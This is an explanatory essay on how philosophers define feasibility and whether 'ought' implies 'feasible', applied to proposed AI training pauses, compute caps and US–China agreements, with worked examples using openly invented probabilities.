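# Feasibility as a constraint on recommendations in AI governance

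## What AI proposals are called infeasible, and in what sense

Researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed limits on how fast or how far developers may advance the most capable AI systems. Critics often answer that such limits are infeasible, meaning either that nobody could bring them about or that nobody could keep them in place. Political philosophers also disagree about how to measure feasibility and whether a recommendation has to be feasible to be correct.

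In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a plan for halting the training of new frontier AI models worldwide, perhaps for ten years. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (an economist, a statistician and a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley), defended the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a commentary that Mint carried in English. They claimed that a global pause is "both feasible and sustainable", in response to the view that the United States and China fear falling behind each other too much to keep a pause going, even if one is possible in principle.

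The two positions are closer than they look. In a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday explained that the group studied only a plan under which both governments want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing. He said the hardest part was possibly "just the political willingness to do it". Much of the claim, then, is that the two states could sustain a pause if they wanted one, and much of the reply is that they will not want one, so both could be true. The commentary goes somewhat further, arguing that monitoring and the prospect of future losses would discourage a state from cheating once a pause had begun, but it concedes that policymakers may lack the patience.

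### The proposals

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training compute is the total computation used in training, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained its model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations per second, 100,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in five months.

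A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on training compute or on the hardware that supplies it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would limit the hardware. It would outlaw the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a hostile commentary in the Washington Free Beacon. Under a cap, developers can still train whatever they can within the limit, and they may get more capability from the same compute as their algorithms improve.

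A moratorium, or pause, halts training above some level for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary halt that the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference, as a stopgap until better measures let training resume. The Berkeley group would instead build the halt into hardware, through chips that run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. Caps and moratoriums can overlap, because a moratorium can use a compute cap as its threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which participants could not agree on what "pause" meant, although there was some agreement that a successful one would ban frontier models, for example those using more training compute than GPT-4.

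An agreed slower pace is a less demanding proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has since adopted one small measure of this kind, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei also wants a wait written into law, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, gives its length as 60 to 90 days.

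Amodei also ranks possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder to get, and a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves harder still. A full pause would be the hardest, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* This ranking treats feasibility as a matter of degree, which not every philosophical account allows.

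It matters which of these proposals a critic has in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause that would bind both America and China, and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical literature, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood calls the general mistake "substantive slippage", in which people judge one thing infeasible because they judge something else infeasible. In his example, they dismiss a carbon-neutral economy when they have shown, at most, that a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices is infeasible.

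### Recommendations, predictions and evaluations

A normative recommendation is a claim about what an agent ought to do, while a prediction is a claim about what the agent will do. "The United States and China ought to negotiate a verified pause" and "they will not negotiate one" are compatible, just as a doctor can rightly advise a patient to stop smoking while expecting him to continue.

Much of the press criticism that calls AI proposals infeasible is a prediction that they won't be adopted. In Semafor's *View*, a columnist compared an earlier plan for a US–China pause to "a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed, and added that brave global leadership is scarce. He may well be right, but a forecast of what leaders will choose does not show that they lack the means to choose otherwise. Southwood gives two examples of this difference. It is virtually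 certain that Australia will not invade Tuvalu, and that Southwood will not do a chicken-dance in front of his boss, yet both are feasible. Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, also separates prediction from feasibility in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. After describing the political reaction to Amodei's proposal, he concluded "I guess it ain't happening", and then examined the proposal anyway.

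Predictions still bear on recommendations when they concern someone else's conduct. A government deciding whether to halt its own developers has to predict what the rival government will do, because halting alone may be unwise even if it would be safe for both to halt. That prediction plays the same role in the decision as any other fact about the government's circumstances.

Recommendations also differ from evaluations. A prescriptive claim is about what a particular agent ought to do, such as that Congress ought to cap training compute. An evaluative claim ranks states of affairs, regardless of who could bring them about. For example, a world in which nobody trains such models for ten years would be safer than ours. Southwood credits the philosopher Anca Gheaus with observing that one sentence can make either kind of claim. "Justice requires Australia to close its offshore processing centres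 for asylum-seekers this week" may mean that Australia ought to close them, or only that there will not be perfect justice unless they close this week. On Gheaus's view, the evaluative claim can be true when the prescriptive one is false, and this may happen precisely when the closure is infeasible. Proving that no government could bring about a ten-year pause therefore does not refute the claim that the world would be better with one.

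A recommendation is addressed to a particular actor, so calling it infeasible means that this actor can't carry it out. Any leading developer could in theory slow its own work at any time, as the Los Angeles Times points out, but no single developer can stop all the others. For a given company, then, "a pause is infeasible" may be false if it refers to the company's own training runs and true if it refers to the whole industry's.

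### Six kinds of obstacle

Critics who call a proposal infeasible may have different obstacles in mind, which vary in how fixed they are and in who could remove them.

Some obstacles are physical. The Berkeley plan depends on inference-only chips, which factories would need time to produce. Meanwhile, the world would still have chips that can train models, and no treaty could change that immediately. A pause that relied only on the new chips from its first day would be physically impossible, which is why Fithian told Nautilus that the plan must also govern existing chips.

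An obstacle is technical when the world lacks a tool or method that it might later acquire. A speed limit on self-improving AI, for example, would require a way to measure the speed. The Cold War arms agreements that Amodei takes as his model capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre training its successor model "looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes", in the words of The New Indian Express. Many people in the industry concede that the tools are missing. An open letter that Fortune (2026) reported in July said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier. Rather than treating this as a reason to drop the idea, the letter called on the US government to support an international effort to build them.

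Some obstacles are economic. Manufacturers can already build chips with a single model wired into them, but these are a poor investment while developers replace their models so often. Eichengreen and colleagues expect the chips to become a better investment under a pause, because the models would stop changing. The chips look uneconomic partly because nobody has yet adopted the policy that would need them, so a critic who assumed that prices would stay the same would overstate the difficulty.

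Competition law is a legal obstacle to a pause agreed among AI developers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal among competitors to limit output without hearing any justification for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that an agreed pause might fall under this rule. Features that would make the pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defection, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. He argues only that the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages could deter developers, not that they would certainly lose. The obstacle does not apply to a developer that pauses on its own, because it makes no agreement. It would also largely disappear if Congress required the pause by statute,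 because developers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

However, Congress would have to want to act, and Felstead thinks this is the least likely remedy in the near term. An obstacle is political in this sense when the people with authority to adopt a measure refuse to do so or cannot gather the support for it. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 is the obvious example. Alberto also cites the reaction of China's *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

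A measure faces a motivational obstacle when the people who would have to carry it out will not do their part or cannot bring themselves to. When an open letter in 2023 asked every AI lab to pause for six months, no lab did. Felstead thinks this was clearly because none could be confident that the others would follow. The line between political and motivational obstacles is not sharp, and it depends on whom the recommendation addresses. Trump's refusal is a political obstacle for a company that wants a treaty, but it is a motivational obstacle if the recommendation is addressed to Trump himself.

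The six kinds also affect one another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on when a pause between the United States and China would hold, starts from the objection that a government which restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme. That fear is motivational, but its strength depends on hardware and on how quickly a state could detect and answer a secret advance, which is partly a technical matter. If the stock of compute keeps growing while both sides honour the pause, a state that cheated would need less time to reach the frozen frontier. A critic who says only that the two countries "would never keep to it" does not separate these factors, and better inspection or a limit on new chips might weaken the objection even if neither country trusted the other more.

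### The objection step by step

Set out in full, the argument from infeasibility has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody ought to do what is infeasible for them.
2. This proposal is infeasible for the agents it addresses.
3. So it is not the case that those agents ought to carry it out.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it only removes an obligation. It does not make trying wrong, and it leaves open whether the same agents ought to do something smaller that is within their power, such as paying for research on verification.

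The argument also needs "infeasible" to mean the same thing in both premises, and casual versions of it don't meet this requirement. Suppose a critic supports premise 2 by showing that the United States and China are very unlikely to agree. For the conclusion to follow, premise 1 would have to mean that nobody ought to do what they are very unlikely to do. Hardly anyone believes that, since it would imply that habitual tax evaders have no duty to pay their taxes. Premise 1 is more plausible if "infeasible" describes something an agent could not bring about, but then showing that an agreement is unlikely is not enough to establish premise 2.

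Premise 1 is a philosophical claim about what follows from infeasibility, so a census of chips or a survey of voters could not confirm or refute it. Premise 2 is largely empirical, and evidence for it can come from engineers, lawyers, historians and pollsters, but someone first has to decide what would count as infeasible. Judgements about it are also easy to get wrong. Besides slippage from one proposal to another, Southwood lists the confusion of "infeasible" with "unlikely", and what he calls normative contamination, where people judge something infeasible because they think it is wrong. Someone who believes that a pause would cause deaths by delaying new medicines has an argument against pausing, but the argument is about harms and benefits, and calling the pause infeasible hides it.

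Three questions follow.

According to Southwood, many people are torn over whether premise 1 is true. Demanding the infeasible looks like wishful thinking, but excusing everyone who cannot comply seems too lenient, especially when they helped cause their own inability.

It is not obvious whether refusal counts as infeasibility under premise 2. Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Suppose every developer took that position and none moved first. Each could accurately report that a general pause was beyond its power, even though the main obstacle would be the conduct of companies in the same position. One could call the pause infeasible or say that the developers are collectively declining to pause, depending on how one treats unwillingness and whether one asks about each company or all of them together.

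Whether advisers should drop proposals with poor prospects is separate from the other two questions. An adviser might reject premise 1 and still leave a hopeless proposal out of a briefing because the minister has only an hour. Another might accept premise 1 and include an unlikely proposal because it could still be feasible. Southwood observes that people use feasibility judgements to set the agenda and stop considering an idea once they judge it infeasible. He thinks this practice calls for caution because errors in those judgements are common. Timing makes advising on AI harder still. Holliday told Nautilus that the options policymakers consider reasonable might change rapidly if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.

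## How philosophers define feasibility

Whether a cap or a moratorium is infeasible for the agents it addresses depends partly on what "infeasible" means, and philosophers have proposed several definitions. Most want one that falls between "possible" and "likely". Two cases from Brennan and Southwood's *Feasibility in action and attitude*, recounted in Guillery's *The Concept of Feasibility*, show why neither word is enough. Someone with no medical training could, by luck, make exactly the movements that a brain operation requires, so it is possible for him to operate successfully, but hardly anyone would call it feasible. A lazy parent may be very unlikely to get out of bed at the weekend to watch his daughter play hockey, but it is clearly feasible for him to go.

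### The chance of success if one tries

Brennan and Southwood concluded that an action is feasible for an agent who would have a reasonable chance of success if they tried. Philosophers call this the conditional probability account. On this account, surgery is infeasible for an untrained person, who would almost certainly fail, but getting to a match is feasible for a parent who would almost certainly get there if they tried. The agent's chance of trying is irrelevant, so nobody can make an action infeasible for themselves merely by being unlikely to attempt it.

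Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, divided the idea into a yes-or-no version and a version that comes in degrees, which philosophers call binary and scalar feasibility. Write O for an outcome, A for an action open to some agent, and P(O | A) for the probability of O given that the agent does A. Then:

- Binary: O is feasible if and only if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one available action A.
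- Scalar: the degree to which O is feasible equals P(O | A) for whichever available action gives O its best chance.

She uses the best action so that an outcome does not count as less feasible just because the agent could also pursue it badly. For example, how feasible it is for someone to break a window depends on what would happen if they threw a brick at it. Staring at the window would not break it, but that does not make breaking it less feasible.

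Hard constraints determine whether an outcome is feasible at all. They include logic and the laws of nature, which apply to everyone at all times, and limits on a particular agent or period, such as the most a builder could possibly spend on a project. Soft constraints make success less likely but not impossible. Lawford-Smith's main examples are the economic system, political institutions and culture, and she adds the motivation of everyone other than the agent. Her earlier paper with Pablo Gilabert used the same distinction in two tests, which Hamlin quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017). Under the binary test, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if no hard constraint prevents it. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible for X than another is for Y if, given the soft constraints, X would be more likely to achieve the first by trying than Y would be to achieve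 the second.

The binary test excludes very little. Strictly applied, it even counts success by the untrained surgeon as feasible, because the chance is tiny but not zero. Lawford-Smith accepts a weak test because she does not want to discard very good outcomes that might be attainable. She relies mostly on the scalar version, with which an adviser can weigh a low chance of success against the value of the outcome and the risks of the attempt. On her account, difficulty affects feasibility only by changing the chance of success. Betting all one's money on black at a casino is easy, but the chance of doubling it is slightly under half. An exhausting project can be highly feasible if the person who takes it on would succeed.

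The best-known problem with the conditional account concerns people who cannot try. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood describes Alarice, a concert pianist with a pathological aversion to the tune Chopsticks. She would easily succeed if she tried to play it, so playing it is feasible for her on that account, even though she can't bring herself to try. Lawford-Smith makes an exception for very strong pathologies, arguing that such a person would not succeed even if she made the mental effort.

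Guillery doubts that any single reading of "trying" can deal with these cases. If it means carrying out the steps, then crossing a plank over a 500-metre chasm is feasible for someone who is too afraid of heights ever to step onto it. If it means only setting out to do so, then writing a book review is infeasible for anyone who would get distracted and give up. The same ambiguity arises for governments. If a government signs a ten-year agreement and loses interest in the third year, how feasible the agreement was for it depends partly on whether it tried and failed or stopped trying.

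### Feasible for whom, and by when

A judgment about feasibility must specify an agent, an action or outcome, and a time. Lawford-Smith's example is emigration from North Korea. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving, because he only has to decide to. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim lifting the restrictions. These judgments don't contradict each other, since Kim's motivation is a soft constraint on Australia but does not count as a constraint on him. Lawford-Smith's doctoral thesis, *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* (2010), had already suggested that theorists often talk past each other because they have not specified the agent.

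Feasibility also depends on how the outcome is described. Suppose that Jonathan will run ten kilometres only if Stephanie threatens to put dairy products in his vegan meals. It is then feasible *that* Jonathan runs, because Stephanie can make it happen. Whether running is feasible *for* Jonathan depends on what he can do himself. Stephanie's threat counts as a way to achieve the goal if the goal is only that he runs, but not if it is that he runs for his own reasons.

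Feasibility depends on time because people can acquire options. Citizens who have not registered cannot vote today, but they can register online and vote on election day. Lawford-Smith does not extend this reasoning without limit. Every country could take steps that would make global carbon neutrality possible if all the others took similar steps, but that does not make global neutrality feasible for any one country, because each depends on the rest.

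### An invented example

Suppose the proposal is a ten-year cap on training compute that binds both the United States and China. The probabilities below are invented. If the United States tries to bring the cap about, there is a 0.2 chance that the two governments reach an agreement. If they do, there is a 0.7 chance that they get verification working, and if they manage that too, there is a 0.5 chance that the cap lasts the full ten years. The chance of success is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07. Multiplying is correct because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

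If both powers try together, agreement is no longer in doubt, so the 0.2 becomes 1. The chance of success rises to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, assuming that their joint effort doesn't make the later steps more likely to succeed. If a single AI company tries alone, the chance is near zero because a company can't conclude a treaty or bind its competitors, though it might persuade a government to act.

A binary account turns these numbers into a yes or a no, depending on the threshold. Lawford-Smith's binary test requires only a chance above zero. Brennan and Southwood require a reasonable chance, for which the table shows two possible thresholds.

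| Who tries | Chance of success | Any chance above zero | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Near zero | Feasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| The United States | 0.07 | Feasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| Both powers together | 0.35 | Feasible | Feasible | Infeasible |

A scalar account needs no threshold. The cap is five times as feasible for the two powers together as for the United States alone, and hardly feasible for the company. Two people who accept all these chances could still disagree about whether the cap is feasible if one requires a chance of 0.3 and the other 0.5.

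The verdicts also change with the period. If the risk of collapse is the same every year, a cap with a 0.5 chance of surviving ten years has about a 0.71 chance of surviving five. A five-year cap then has about a 0.10 chance of success if the United States tries and just under a 0.5 chance if both powers try. A small revision to any input would put the joint effort above the stricter threshold, whereas on a scalar account it would change the degree of feasibility only slightly.

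### The feasibility frontier

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects to Lawford-Smith's view that the laws of nature rule proposals out, while money, technology and institutions only make them more or less feasible. He thinks there are hard limits on what money, technology and institutions can achieve, even if those limits are difficult to discover. Ordinary speakers seem to agree. When the Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan said that 2017 was not a feasible date for an African free trade regime to begin, he did not mean that starting then would break a law of nature.

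Wiens adapts the production possibility frontier from economics, which marks the limit of the combinations of goods that an economy can produce with its labour, capital, materials and methods. He widens the inputs to include institutions, technology and people's capacity to be motivated. On his account, a state of affairs is feasible only if people could attain resources that would enable them to realise it, and the feasibility frontier is the outer boundary of the states of affairs that meet this condition. Current resources do not fix the boundary by themselves, because people can invest resources or convert one kind into another. A government could, for instance, increase its institutional capacity by spending money on training inspectors.

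He makes this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An outcome is feasible only if it occurs in at least one possible world consistent with four facts about the actual world at the time: the resources people have, the ways they can convert them, the processes through which resources produce social results, and the existing state of affairs. For the outcome to be feasible for a particular agent, the agent's actions must also be part of the process. If there is a deadline, only worlds where the outcome occurs in time count.

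The resources also have to be available together. Wiens imagines a goal that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A society might be able to obtain any one of these but not all of them, because what it uses to obtain one can't be used to obtain another. A government might be able to pay for inspections or for replacing existing chips, but not for both. Hamlin uses the term "co-feasibility" for whether actions can be carried out together, and warns that judging actions one at a time will tend to miss it.

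On this account, the invented cap meets the condition as long as one accessible future contains it, so the difference between 0.07 and 0.35 has no effect. Wiens thinks that probabilities matter when people choose a policy but not when they judge feasibility. The cap would be infeasible if a necessary input were missing, such as a verification method that nobody could develop in time. The missing input could also be motivation. Wiens excludes options that people cannot bring themselves to choose, though not options that they simply do not choose. Well-meaning agents can lack the necessary motivation when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate. He suggests that this happened when international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars.

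Possibility is again too weak a test, because there is probably an accessible world in which the untrained surgeon gets lucky. Wiens therefore offers his condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a proposal that meets it may still be infeasible for some other reason. Guillery thinks that even this is unstable, because Wiens does not say how many times people may transform their resources. A limit of one transformation would exclude a policy that requires a government to change public opinion and then raise money, but with no limit the account excludes almost nothing. For example, some series of changes would surely lead to proportional representation in the United Kingdom, yet a person who calls that infeasible may have a good point.

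Wiens himself doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. For a ten-year cap, his account is therefore more useful for identifying which resources to investigate than for deciding whether the cap is feasible. Hamlin would divide the investigation further, into resources, values, human motivation and institutions, and would relate each to what people know at the time. In the early twentieth century, for example, space flight was compatible with the laws of nature but infeasible given the technology that people then understood.

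### Incentives

Stemplowska, in *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), keeps the basic idea of the conditional account but thinks it counts too many actions as feasible. Roughly, she counts an action as feasible if the agent would probably carry it out successfully when offered some incentive. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, quotes her further condition that the incentive must be conceptually possible, though nobody needs to be able to offer it. The lazy parent would presumably get up for a large enough prize. No prize would get Alarice to play Chopsticks, so playing it is infeasible for her.

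An incentive can make an agent try, but the agent must also be likely to succeed. In the invented example, even with an irresistible incentive, the United States would have only a 0.07 chance of securing the cap, which is not "likely" in any ordinary sense. An incentive for both governments would raise the chance to 0.35, which is still too low if "likely" means more likely than not.

The incentive account has trouble with people who have firm commitments. Someone might refuse to kill a person they love whatever the incentive, yet in a sense they could do it. Stemplowska added a clause for moral commitments, under which an action is also feasible if an incentive would induce the agent to do it had the agent not considered it wrong. Guillery replies that commitments need not be moral. A stubborn person might resolve to finish a project whatever happens, and no incentive would induce her to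 stop, although she could easily stop if she wanted to. Southwood doubts that anyone can say which beliefs and feelings to set aside without first deciding which actions are open to the agent, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

### Fit for deliberation

Southwood's own account begins with what people use feasibility judgements for. Suppose someone recovering from a surfing accident is deciding whether to surf again. Her enjoyment is a reason to surf, and the danger is a reason not to. The feasibility of surfing shows only that she has a decision to make, so it is not a further reason to surf. Southwood concludes that an action is feasible for an agent when it is a fitting object of the agent's deliberation.

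Southwood thinks that whether it is fitting to deliberate about an action depends on the aim of deliberation, which is to determine what one will do by deciding what to do. Three sorts of action defeat this aim: those the agent cannot perform, those the agent cannot decide to perform, and those that a decision would not reliably produce. Alarice, for example, cannot decide to play Chopsticks. A blindfolded darts player can decide to hit the bullseye 100 times in a row, but succeeding would be a fluke. By contrast, Southwood can fittingly deliberate about reading the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, even though he is virtually certain never to read them. Whether deliberation is fitting depends on the facts, whatever the agent believes. People may reasonably deliberate about how to rescue ten trapped miners, but if the miners are already dead, rescuing them is not a fitting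 object of deliberation.

Southwood uses the same test against cost-based accounts, on which a proposal is infeasible if its costs are unacceptable. A government may be wrong even to consider a utopia that would require massive violations of human rights. But the government could still decide to pursue that utopia, so it remains something the government can deliberate about despite the costs.

One objection is that the account is empty because it does not name the property that makes an action fit for deliberation. Southwood partly accepts this. He suspects that the property is some kind of disposition, but he allows that it could be a probability and that the probability required might vary with the stakes. The account therefore gives no definite answer about the 0.07 case, but it does help to distinguish proposing a ten-year cap from bringing one about. An American decision would reliably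 produce an American proposal for the cap, but not the cap itself. The government could therefore fittingly deliberate about whether to make the proposal, even if the cap counts as infeasible for it.

### When the agent is a group

The figure of 0.35 assumes that the United States and China try together, but it is not obvious that they form an agent that can try. Lawford-Smith discusses a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. It is feasible for a nearby fruit-pickers' union to get them picked, because the union has a procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members. It is not feasible for a crowd in which only one person is willing to help, even though the crowd has enough people to do the work. Lawford-Smith counts individuals and organised groups as agents that can try, but not uncoordinated collections of people.

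On her account, the cap's feasibility would be 0.35 for a joint body that the two governments had set up with the power to decide for both. Without such a body, each government has to treat the other's willingness as a soft constraint, and the cap's feasibility for the United States is 0.07. The United States could, among other things, try to create such a body to bring the cap about.

A group with a decision procedure can try to do something even when its members disagree. For example, a union can call a strike that a minority voted against, and a legislature can pass a law that many of its members oppose. Such a group plausibly tries when its procedure settles on an action and it directs its members to do their parts. If some of them then refuse, the group is less likely to succeed.

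The difficulty is deciding whose agreement counts as part of trying. Under the American constitution, the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the senators voting must consent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 0.2 chance of agreement combines a 0.5 chance that China accepts with a 0.4 chance that the Senate then consents. If "the United States tries" means that the president tries, the chance of a successful cap is still 0.07. If it means that the president and the Senate both try, the Senate's consent is assumed and the chance is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.175. The larger number is little use to a president for judging what he can achieve against a hostile Senate, but it is the right one for judging what the American state could do.

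Stemplowska (2016) argues that some collective actions that look feasible are not. On her view at the time, the agents must know how to perform the action and respond appropriately to incentives. Southwood discusses one of her examples, in which everyone alive secures world peace by treating each other with kindness. They would presumably succeed if they all tried, so a conditional account that treats them as a group implies that world peace is feasible, even though humanity has no means of selecting this policy.

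Unlike Lawford-Smith, Southwood thinks that feasibility can apply to groups that are not agents, because even two bitter enemies can deliberate about where to hold a duel. Groups deliberate by trying to reach a joint decision. If their disagreement is intractable, or they have no mechanism for deciding, they cannot reach one and the action is infeasible for them. He mentions the disagreement between the United States and China over the South China Sea as a possible intractable case. To apply his account to the cap, we need to know whether the two governments are unable to agree or just have not agreed so far. The 0.35 does not help with this, because it applies only if they have already agreed.

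### One word, several meanings

The philosophers discussed so far look for one correct meaning of "feasible", or for one binary and one scalar meaning. Guillery thinks the word has many meanings, and that a sensible reply to "Is it feasible?" is "Holding what fixed?" Suppose a minor party wants to introduce participatory democracy. If it is considering whether to assemble a coalition in the current parliament, it should probably hold fixed public opinion, the electoral system and the other parties' strength, and the reform may then be infeasible. If it is considering a long campaign to change public opinion, it would be odd to hold public opinion fixed.

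Under Guillery's definition, a speaker first chooses which facts to hold fixed. An outcome is feasible for an agent if, with those facts fixed, the agent's intentional action could bring it about "safely and competently". These two conditions exclude luck by requiring that the result depend enough on the agent's skill and that the agent not have been likely to fail in similar circumstances. For example, a snooker player who makes a difficult shot one time in eight cannot feasibly make it in a single attempt, but can feasibly make it in about eight attempts.

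The ten-year cap is therefore infeasible if one holds fixed either government's refusal to sign, but it may be feasible if one holds fixed only their institutions and technology. A critic and a supporter could both be right. Guillery does not say which facts to hold fixed for a given question, which is a weakness of the view. He also concedes that someone might find a single definition that fits all the cases.

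Carey agrees that there are several kinds of feasibility judgement and distinguishes them by purpose. People use them to choose what to deliberate about, decide whom to blame, predict what will happen, and compare a proposal with similar ones that have succeeded elsewhere. The chance of success if the agent tries may be the right measure for blame, but prediction also requires the chance that the agent will try. If the United States has a 0.1 chance of trying for the invented cap and a 0.07 chance of succeeding if it tries, the chance that it tries and succeeds is 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007.

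Carey's own example is a campaign against capital punishment in a place where complaints about the cost persuade voters but appeals to human dignity do not. The campaigners would be irresponsible to plan as if voters cared about dignity, even though the voters could have cared and may deserve blame for not doing so. Southwood rejects this kind of pluralism because he thinks people consistently treat feasibility as settling what is worth deliberating about. Carey replies that people also use it to choose among options already under discussion. A government that is already considering both a cap and an agreed slower pace will still want to know which is more feasible.

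## Whether "ought" implies "feasible"

People who agree on how feasible a compute cap is can still disagree about what follows. Some philosophers treat feasibility as a requirement on normative theory. On their view, it is false that an agent ought to do something infeasible, however good the result would be. Others treat feasibility as a descriptive condition that matters only when people apply a theory. On this view, the theory determines what justice or safety requires, while feasibility limits how much of it people can achieve for now.

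In *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?*, Southwood illustrates the dispute with Pecunia, an imaginary country where most of the middle class cannot bring themselves to work as hard for less money. This makes it infeasible for the Pecunians to help the poor through progressive taxation. It seems unrealistic to say they ought to do it anyway, but too lenient to excuse them, since the obstacle is a fault in their own character.

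The competing views can be compared on three claims about AI: "a wiser world would restrain AI", "the US government ought to seek a cap" and "this company ought to stop now". The first includes no instruction to anyone. The second is that a particular agent ought to attempt something, and the third is that a particular agent ought to complete an action at once.

### Arguments for the requirement

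One argument extends a principle that many philosophers already accept, that "ought" implies "can". By that principle, nobody has a duty to be in two cities at the same time. Supporters of the stricter principle think the same reasoning covers actions that an agent is able to perform but cannot bring himself to choose. If the point of telling people what they ought to do is to guide their choices, someone who cannot choose an action is no easier to guide towards it than someone who physically cannot perform it. Opponents reject this step because a broken leg stops a person from running whatever he wants, whereas the only obstacle for someone who cannot bring himself to act is his own will, and it is not obvious that a defect of will cancels a duty in the same way.

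A second argument is that advice nobody can follow is pointless. Telling the Pecunians to raise taxes would be a waste of time. But a statement can be pointless to make and still be true. Advice can also change what people can bring themselves to do, so an adviser may not know whether it is pointless until after giving it.

The requirement also seems to protect people from unfair demands, since it looks unfair to impose a duty on someone who cannot fulfil it and then blame them for failing. But how unfair this is depends on how they became unable to fulfil it. Suppose an AI company signed contracts that would bankrupt it if it ever paused. If infeasibility always cancelled duties, the company could escape a duty to pause by signing such contracts.

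Even if the requirement is correct, it rules out fewer AI proposals than critics tend to assume. It applies to the claim about a wiser world only if someone turns that claim into an instruction. The claim about the government meets the requirement if seeking a cap is feasible, and the United States can open negotiations even if they are likely to fail. The requirement does not imply that nobody ought to *try* to do the infeasible; Southwood treats that as a separate idea. The company would very probably succeed in stopping its own training runs if it tried, so the requirement threatens the claim about the company only if the people in charge cannot bring themselves to stop and that inability counts as infeasibility.

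### Arguments against it

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Facts and Principles* (2003) that people's most basic principles do not rest on any facts, and so do not rest on facts about feasibility. His argument can be put in terms of AI:

1. Someone believes that governments ought to cap training compute, because very large training runs might produce systems that nobody can control.
2. That fact supports a cap only because of a further principle, such as that governments ought to protect their citizens from grave dangers.
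3. The further principle may rest on a fact too, perhaps that citizens cannot protect themselves alone. If so, a still more basic principle explains why that fact matters.
4. The chain cannot go on for ever, because nobody holds an infinite series of principles. It must end in a principle that does not depend on any fact.

Someone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" might object that even the last principle depends on what people can do. Cohen answered that the basic principle is then conditional: people ought to do this *if* they can, and learning that they can't does not refute it.

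This answer protects basic principles but does little for particular proposals. Cohen distinguished principles from rules of regulation, which people adopt to achieve certain effects and should choose in light of the facts. A compute cap is such a rule, so evidence that states would evade it could show that it is a bad rule without casting doubt on the duty to protect citizens.

Gheaus argues that the concept of justice has no feasibility condition. If justice could require only what is feasible, a society might become just by losing the means to correct its injustices. Dismissing all its labour inspectors might leave a government unable to enforce decent conditions in factories, but it would not make the factories fairer. Gheaus also thinks that calling a situation unjust helps even when nobody can fix it yet, because it gives people something to aim for.

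David Estlund defends standards that people will probably never meet. He argues that people's failure to live up to a standard does not show that the standard is wrong, partly because "won't" does not mean "can't". For example, people will always tell some harmful lies, but that does not entitle them to. Estlund treats proposals for laws and institutions differently. He thinks a proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will behave, and that a society should not set up institutions whose rules its members cannot bring themselves to follow.

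None of the three, then, gives governments a reason to adopt a cap that would fail. Their arguments mostly defend claims like the one about a wiser world. Estlund's also defends the claim about the company, because a forecast that it will keep training does not show that it is permitted to. But disagreement remains about people like the Pecunians. Their opponents want to say that the Pecunians are doing something wrong, not just that Pecunian society falls short of an ideal.

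### Four uses of "ought"

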